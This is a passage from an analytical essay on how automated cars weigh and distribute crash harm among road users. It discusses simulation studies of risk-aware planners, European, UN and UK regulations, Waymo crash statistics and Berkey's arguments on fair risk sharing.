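Scoring only the greatest harm turned out badly for every group, with a total close to that of the standard planner. A likely reason is that the term ignores probability, so the car may accept a likely crash to avoid a slightly worse but very unlikely one. Leben's algorithm compares probabilities of survival, so this result does not refute him, but it suggests that his prediction of fewer fatal collisions needs testing before anyone relies on it.

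The risk ceiling had a much larger effect than the two distributive terms. With the survey weights, a ceiling of one in 100,000 reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00 and hardly changed its distribution among the groups. Lowering the ceiling to one in a million raised the total to 12.73. Geisslinger thinks the total rose because the simulated vehicles follow fixed tracks, so slowing down or stopping can cause accidents that real drivers would avoid.

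The test is somewhat artificial because the other vehicles follow fixed tracks. One may slowly drive into the back of the automated car because nothing makes it brake. Geisslinger and colleagues also had to leave out the responsibility term, since only the automated car could act to prevent a collision. Many of the hand-made scenarios are extremely hard, and the winning planners in a 2023 competition on the same platform solved only 36 to 50 per cent of their scenarios. The harm totals therefore do not predict injuries on real roads. When the paper appeared, TUM (2023) said that the software had run only in simulation and that the university planned to test it on the road in its research vehicle, EDGAR.

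### Risk as other road users see it

The Munich planner estimates every risk from the information available to the automated car. Tolksdorf and colleagues think this leaves out what other road users know. For example, a car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may have a clear view of that driver, who doesn't know the car is there. Their planner therefore also estimates how uncertain each road user is about what the automated car will do next.

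In one scenario, the car has to merge into a line of traffic. It accelerates into a narrow gap if the other drivers can predict its movements well, and otherwise slows down and waits for a larger one.

Switching from the egoistic to the collective setting slightly raised the risk to the car and lowered the risk to each of the other road users. The car lost very little time. At T-junctions, it travelled between 51.7 and 52.0 metres on average under the collective setting and 52.3 metres under the egoistic one.

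There is no good model yet of how uncertain other people are about an automated car, so Tolksdorf and colleagues set three levels of uncertainty by hand. T-junctions account for 547 of the 683 scenarios, and the paper gives no separate results for pedestrians or cyclists. More importantly for the argument about distribution, the collective score is a plain average, with no extra weight for anyone who is worse off. Like the Munich results, these mainly support counting other people's risk at all.

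### A car that learns the weighting

Li and Okhrin trained a neural network with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The network chooses a target speed, a position in the lane and how far ahead to plan, and conventional controllers steer the car. They rewarded the network for speed and progress and trained it to keep a separate risk score below a limit. In the "ethical" mode, this score combines the Munich terms for average risk, differences in risk and greatest harm, without the responsibility discount. In the "selfish" mode, it covers only the risk to the automated car. A "standard" version has no risk score.

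The network trained on 1,300 scenarios recorded by Waymo vehicles. Li and Okhrin then tested it on 75 that it had never encountered.

| Version and cost limit | Risk to the automated car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no limit | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish, 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical, 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| Selfish, 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Ethical, 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Selfish, 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
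| Ethical, 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |

At the two stricter limits, the ethical mode was safer even for the automated car. Li and Okhrin infer that protecting others also benefits the car, since traffic is interactive. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because neither network had to minimise its cost, only to keep it below the limit. If the selfish network had minimised the car's own risk, it would have kept the car at least as safe as the ethical one did, because it could have driven the same way. The ethical cost adds up three terms and the selfish cost has only one, so the same limit is stricter in the ethical mode unless the weights compensate. The ethical mode may have been safer for the car's passengers just because its limit forced more careful driving.

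The results also depend on how the network learns. Serious risks are rare in recorded traffic, so Li and Okhrin made the network practise more often on the most informative moments. At a limit of 0.6, the ethical mode's risk to others was 0.165 without this step and 0.071 with it. In another variant, with no memory of earlier moments, the ethical mode put others at more risk (0.213) than the selfish mode did (0.158). The Munich planner picks the path with the lowest score, but a trained network may not do what its cost function rewards, so a regulator who approved the weights would still have to test how the car drives.

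In one test recording, which resembles the running example, the car is behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with a traffic jam in the opposite lane. The standard version tries to squeeze past, while the full ethical version stays behind. Li and Okhrin note that the full ethical version stayed behind although the risk cost gives cyclists no priority. But the reward function does give them some, because in every version, including the standard one, it deducts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting another vehicle. This is also a distributional weighting, and it was part of the training before anyone added the ethical cost.

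A limit on cumulative risk does not protect any particular person either, because the network can stay within the limit by driving very safely past nine cyclists and dangerously close to the tenth.

### What simulation cannot show about fairness

A simulation can show how much harm a weighting shifts and to whom, but not whether the result is fair. In the Munich tests, the distributive terms reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 0.08 units and increased harm to others by 0.39. People who accept both figures can still disagree about whether the tradeoff was worth making.

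The division of harm between groups also depends on which scenarios the researchers chose. With the same planner, a set with more cycle lanes and fewer motorways would produce a different division. To find out whether cyclists bear too much harm, a regulator would need to know the harm per kilometre cycled or per hour on the road, which scenarios lasting a few seconds each don't provide. They also don't show whether the cars repeatedly put the same people at risk.

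People may also change their behaviour once they learn how the cars behave. Pedestrians might step out more often in front of cars that always stop, and Geisslinger and colleagues hope the responsibility discount would discourage this. These tests cannot show whether the discount would work, because the simulated pedestrians follow a fixed track and cannot learn about the cars.

The tests mostly assume that the car perceives its surroundings correctly. Li and Okhrin assume that it detects everyone nearby accurately and in real time, and the Munich planner's probabilities reflect only uncertainty about where other road users will go next. Geisslinger warns that detection may be worse for some groups of people than for others. If the sensors detect a cyclist half a second late, the planner gives that cyclist no weight during that half-second, whatever values the designer has chosen.

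## Checking the rule against the law and the record of fleets

A manufacturer that has chosen a cost function still needs approval to put the car on the road. The main approval rules require automated cars to be at least as safe overall as a competent and careful human driver, and some official texts also restrict who may bear the harm. Crash records from cars already in service can show who is harmed in practice.

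### What the German rules permit

The ninth of the German Ethics Commission's twenty rules covers unavoidable crashes. It prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, sex or physical condition, and it prohibits offsetting one victim against another. Under the rule, programming that generally reduces the number of injuries may still be justifiable, but people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

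Read literally, the permission to reduce the number of injuries favours braking in the running example, because braking injures one person, edging over injures two and crossing over injures three. But counting injuries alone would favour braking even if it killed the cyclist and edging over only bruised two people, which the commission can hardly have meant. Once severity counts too, a designer has to weigh one bad injury against two moderate ones, and the rule gives no guidance on how to do so.

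The ban on personal features rules out extra weight for people whose lives have gone badly, but it allows extra weight for the people the crash would hurt most.

Germany put part of this into law in its 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving. According to Hölzer, the Act requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of the legal interests at stake and put human life first. If every alternative would harm human life, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics.

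The Act ranks the cyclist above a parked car, but it leaves open how to weigh harm to the cyclist against harm to the passenger. The most natural reading of "reduce harm" is to reduce the unweighted total. A manufacturer could still defend edging over by arguing that harm counts for more when it leaves someone very badly off.

Such a ban does not prevent unequal treatment that nobody programmed. Hölzer points out that children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, and that training data may contain too few examples of some groups. To correct this, engineers have to label those groups in the data and check detection for each one separately. A developer who wants to protect children equally therefore has to record who is a child during testing, even though the car must not use age to value anyone's life.

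### Overall risk and risk to each group

In 2020 a group of experts advising the European Commission proposed a test that measures harm to each group separately. Its first recommendation, quoted in *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021), is that automated vehicles should at least not increase the physical harm to their users or to the other road users they meet, compared with a benchmark for these groups under conventional driving. A manufacturer would therefore fail the test if its vehicles made passengers safer but increased harm to other road users.

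The experts also recommended that cars behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists where this is necessary to give them the same protection as other road users. Although the report is only advice, this recommendation supports the cyclist's side of the running example more directly than anything in the German rules.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the binding EU rules for fully automated vehicles. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, find that neither this regulation nor UN Regulation 157, an earlier text on automated lane keeping, defines risk. Both, however, define unreasonable risk as an "overall level of risk" to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a competent and careful human driver. The word "overall" suggests a single total, in which a large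 gain for passengers could offset a loss for cyclists.

The EU regulation also has rules for emergencies, and these do concern how harm is distributed. Like the German Act, it prohibits weighing human lives by personal characteristics. The car must not put the lives of people inside it ahead of those outside, which rules out the egoistic setting that Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated. The car's strategy for avoiding or softening a crash should also account for how vulnerable other road users are. A planner arguably does that already if its harm model predicts worse injuries for cyclists, so the rule does not clearly require further weighting.

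The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the careful and competent human driver as its standard. Ministers must publish safety principles that aim for at least that level of safety, and for safer roads in Great Britain overall. British criminal law already uses a similar phrase. Reed and colleagues explain that a person drives dangerously if their driving falls far below what a competent and careful driver would do, and the danger would be obvious to such a driver.

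In criminal law this standard applies to each instance of driving, so years of good driving do not excuse one dangerously close pass. A fleet average lacks this safeguard, because a fleet could regularly pass cyclists too closely and still injure fewer people than human drivers do. How well the UK Act protects cyclists will therefore depend on whether regulators apply the standard to the way a car drives or only to its average results.

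### What is in force in December 2026

The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) expected it to take effect about a month later, but the treaty procedure gives governments six months from notification to object. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July, so it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

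A companion draft falls under a separate agreement, whose parties include the United States. According to the law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a car that cannot avoid a collision must "aim to mitigate its severity" under the draft. The draft sets no numerical limits and would not automatically change US law. In the running example, edging over makes the collision with the cyclist less severe but also injures the passenger, and it is unclear from the wording whether that complies.

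According to a session report published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), both UN texts rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented case that the car is safe, and monitoring in service. The monitoring could matter most for fairness, because an authority that receives crash reports can sort them by who got hurt.

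The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since 24 March, amends EU rules to remove the limit on vehicle numbers for automated valet parking, as Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment of Automated Valet* (2026) reports. According to the recitals reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law, the limit is 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year, and valet parking is the first use exempted from it.

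| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Commission, 2017 | Advice | Number of injuries, personal features, uninvolved people |
| European Commission experts, 2020 | Advice | Harm to users and to others separately, protection of vulnerable road users |
| German Act on Autonomous Driving, 2021 | In force | Total harm, personal features |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | Overall risk, with limits on swerving |
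| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March 2026 | Overall risk, personal features, people outside the car |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act, 2024 | Passed, with full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 | Overall safety |
| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | Unreasonable risk |

None of these texts sets a value for α. Reed and colleagues want government bodies, with input from citizens, to define the goal functions that cars follow. These functions could differ between regions and change over time. Such a function could contain a weighting, and manufacturers would then no longer choose its strength.

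### Braking as the default

UN Regulation 157 comes closest to deciding the running example. Hölzer lists its three conditions for steering round a hazard instead of braking:

- The manoeuvre is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and for other road users.
- It does not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path.
- It does not force a vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably.

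Crossing over fails the second condition because the car hits the oncoming vehicle. Edging over fails the first because total harm rises from 8 to 9. If edging over did only 2 units of harm to the passenger, total harm would fall to 7, but the passenger would still be worse off than under braking. The result would then depend on whether "at least as safe" applies to everyone together or to each group. The regulation covers lane keeping on roads closed to cyclists, so it would not govern this crash. Hölzer expects the rules for less automated cars to shape those for more automated ones.

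Hölzer also argues that braking should be the default in every crash scenario because it adds less uncertainty than swerving. A car that swerves has to predict how other people will react, including people it has not detected. If it leaves the road, it may run into loose surfaces and obstacles, or roll over. Hölzer adds that a dilemma on the road would most likely arise because somebody broke the law, so swerving could move the harm onto people who obeyed it. In Bigman and Gray's study, 53.1 per cent of participants preferred to spare the law-abiding even when they could choose equal treatment.

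The point about law-breaking does not help with a cyclist who swerved round a pothole. The argument from uncertainty is much stronger, and even a designer who gives extra weight to the worse off should accept it. Suppose edging over sometimes goes wrong and leaves the cyclist at 2 and both the passenger and the oncoming driver at 6. With the British estimate of 0.48 for α and ex post weighting, the car should brake if the chance of that outcome exceeds about 6 per cent. With an α of 1, the limit is about 28 per cent. At the British value, a planner that cannot distinguish a 5 per cent chance from a 10 per cent chance has little basis for edging over.

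But braking puts the whole loss on the cyclist, and a car that stops unexpectedly may be hit from behind. Reed and colleagues cite Goodall's finding, from a study of everyday driving, that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely to be struck from behind as human-driven ones. Goodall thought that where and when the automated vehicles stopped at intersections probably contributed.

Hölzer recommends braking until cars can manage the uncertainty of swerving, so better prediction would weaken the case for braking. Braking by default also gives no guidance on how much room to leave when overtaking a cyclist, which affects far more journeys than emergencies do.

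### A falling total and a rising group

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has compared its cars with human drivers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. In an earlier comparison by Waymo's researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, the cars had 92 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile involving pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer involving cyclists and 96 per cent fewer involving other vehicles at intersections.

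This is better evidence than Waymo had in 2021. Reed and colleagues report that the company reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in simulation and replaced the driver who caused each crash with its own system, which avoided them all. The later figures come from real roads and show no sign that passengers gained at the expense of pedestrians or cyclists. The figures for single groups are less certain than the total because they are based on fewer crashes. They also cannot show whether Waymo could have shared the remaining harm more fairly, since a careful car might produce the same figures with or without a distributional weighting.

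The breakdown matters because the total alone could hide a loss to one group. Hölzer warns that a system optimised to reduce crashes might shift risk from vehicle occupants to vulnerable road users. The invented figures below show people injured per 100 million kilometres driven.

| Group | Human drivers | Automated fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the car itself | 60 | 15 | −75% |
| People in other vehicles | 90 | 40 | −56% |
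| Pedestrians | 30 | 15 | −50% |
| Cyclists | 20 | 30 | +50% |
| Total | 200 | 100 | −50% |

This fleet halves the number of injuries but injures 50% more cyclists. Even a regulator that follows the European experts' first recommendation might miss that increase. If it treats everyone outside the car as one group, injuries in that group fall from 140 to 85, and the fleet passes. The regulator needs a separate figure for cyclists, and preferably one for each level of severity.

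A small fleet may not provide enough data. At the rates in the table, a fleet would be expected to injure 3 cyclists over 10 million kilometres, where human drivers would injure 2. But a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would injure 3 or more about a third of the time, so the regulator could conclude almost nothing. Over 100 million kilometres, a fleet as safe as human drivers would injure 30 or more only about 2 per cent of the time. Records of how closely the cars pass cyclists accumulate much faster and could give an earlier warning.

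The regulator also needs to know how much people cycle. If half the cycling on those streets stopped because people were afraid of the cars, but the number of injured cyclists stayed at 20, the risk per kilometre cycled would have doubled.

### Berkey on sharing the safety gains

Some harm would not appear in a fleet's collision record. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey describes a small car carrying two people that has stopped across a country road in front of an automated SUV. The SUV can hit it, steer into a concrete wall, or cross the other lane to the far shoulder.

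Crossing is safest for the SUV's occupant, who has a 90 per cent chance of escaping unhurt and otherwise suffers only a minor injury. But an oncoming truck may then swerve into the stopped car. Berkey puts the chance of that collision at 70 per cent, and the chance that it kills both people in the car at 90 per cent. The expected number of deaths is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.26 if the SUV crosses, compared with 0.02 if it steers into the wall. Because the SUV will probably hit nothing when it crosses, a regulator looking for such cases would have to examine crashes near automated cars as well as crashes that involve them.

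Berkey proposes that manufacturers should spread road risks as equally as possible among everyone motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a compelling moral reason not to. Reducing total harm generally counts as one. This exception lets the principle avoid the levelling-down objection, but it also makes the principle weaker than it first appears. Minimising total harm already means choosing the wall in the SUV case and braking in the running example.

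Berkey treats pedestrians and cyclists differently because they expose others to little or no risk. People who choose to travel by car should plausibly bear more of the risk that cars create. It may even be wrong to swerve into one pedestrian to protect several occupants. This gives a designer a reason to have the car edge over, although Berkey does not defend the point in detail or say how much more risk occupants should bear.

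Berkey is mainly concerned with wealth. Automated cars will probably be expensive at first, and if they prioritize their occupants, people who cannot afford one would bear more of the remaining risk. Berkey would accept that owners deserve a larger share of the benefit for making the roads safer if everyone could afford an automated car, since those who kept driving would then be choosing to endanger others. But that reasoning does not apply to people who cannot afford to switch.

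Berkey also thinks that minimising total harm will usually equalise risk among vehicle occupants, because nobody knows in advance who will be where in a crash. This is doubtful when vehicles differ in size, as in Goodall's example of the small car and the lorry. Since Berkey generally gives priority to the lower total, the principle would give little protection to the occupants at greater risk.

The main reply is that insisting on fairness could lead to more deaths. Cars that favour their occupants might still make everyone safer, and buyers might refuse any other kind. Suppose that human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year in some region, that cars favouring their occupants would cause 600, and that fairer cars would cause 550 but arrive two years later. Waiting for the fairer cars would result in 800 additional deaths. Once they arrived, they would prevent 50 more deaths a year than the other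 cars, so it would take 16 years to offset the delay.

Berkey agrees that unequal progress would be better than none, but doubts that we must choose between them, because people who learn that an automated car is much safer than their own should be willing to buy it even if it does not favour them. That is optimistic, given how reluctant Bonnefon's participants were to buy such cars. More practically, a regulator could approve cars that lower every group's risk, and require manufacturers to update the software in cars already on the road if the group figures later show an unfair division. This would not help if buyers refused the updated cars too, but taxi passengers do not choose the setting.

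Berkey argues that no manufacturer may be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their occupants. Once one has done so, it is probably permissible for the others to follow, because holding back alone would change nothing. Berkey does not expect many firms to show such restraint and would prefer a legal ban. The EU already prohibits fully automated vehicles from putting lives inside the car ahead of lives outside it.
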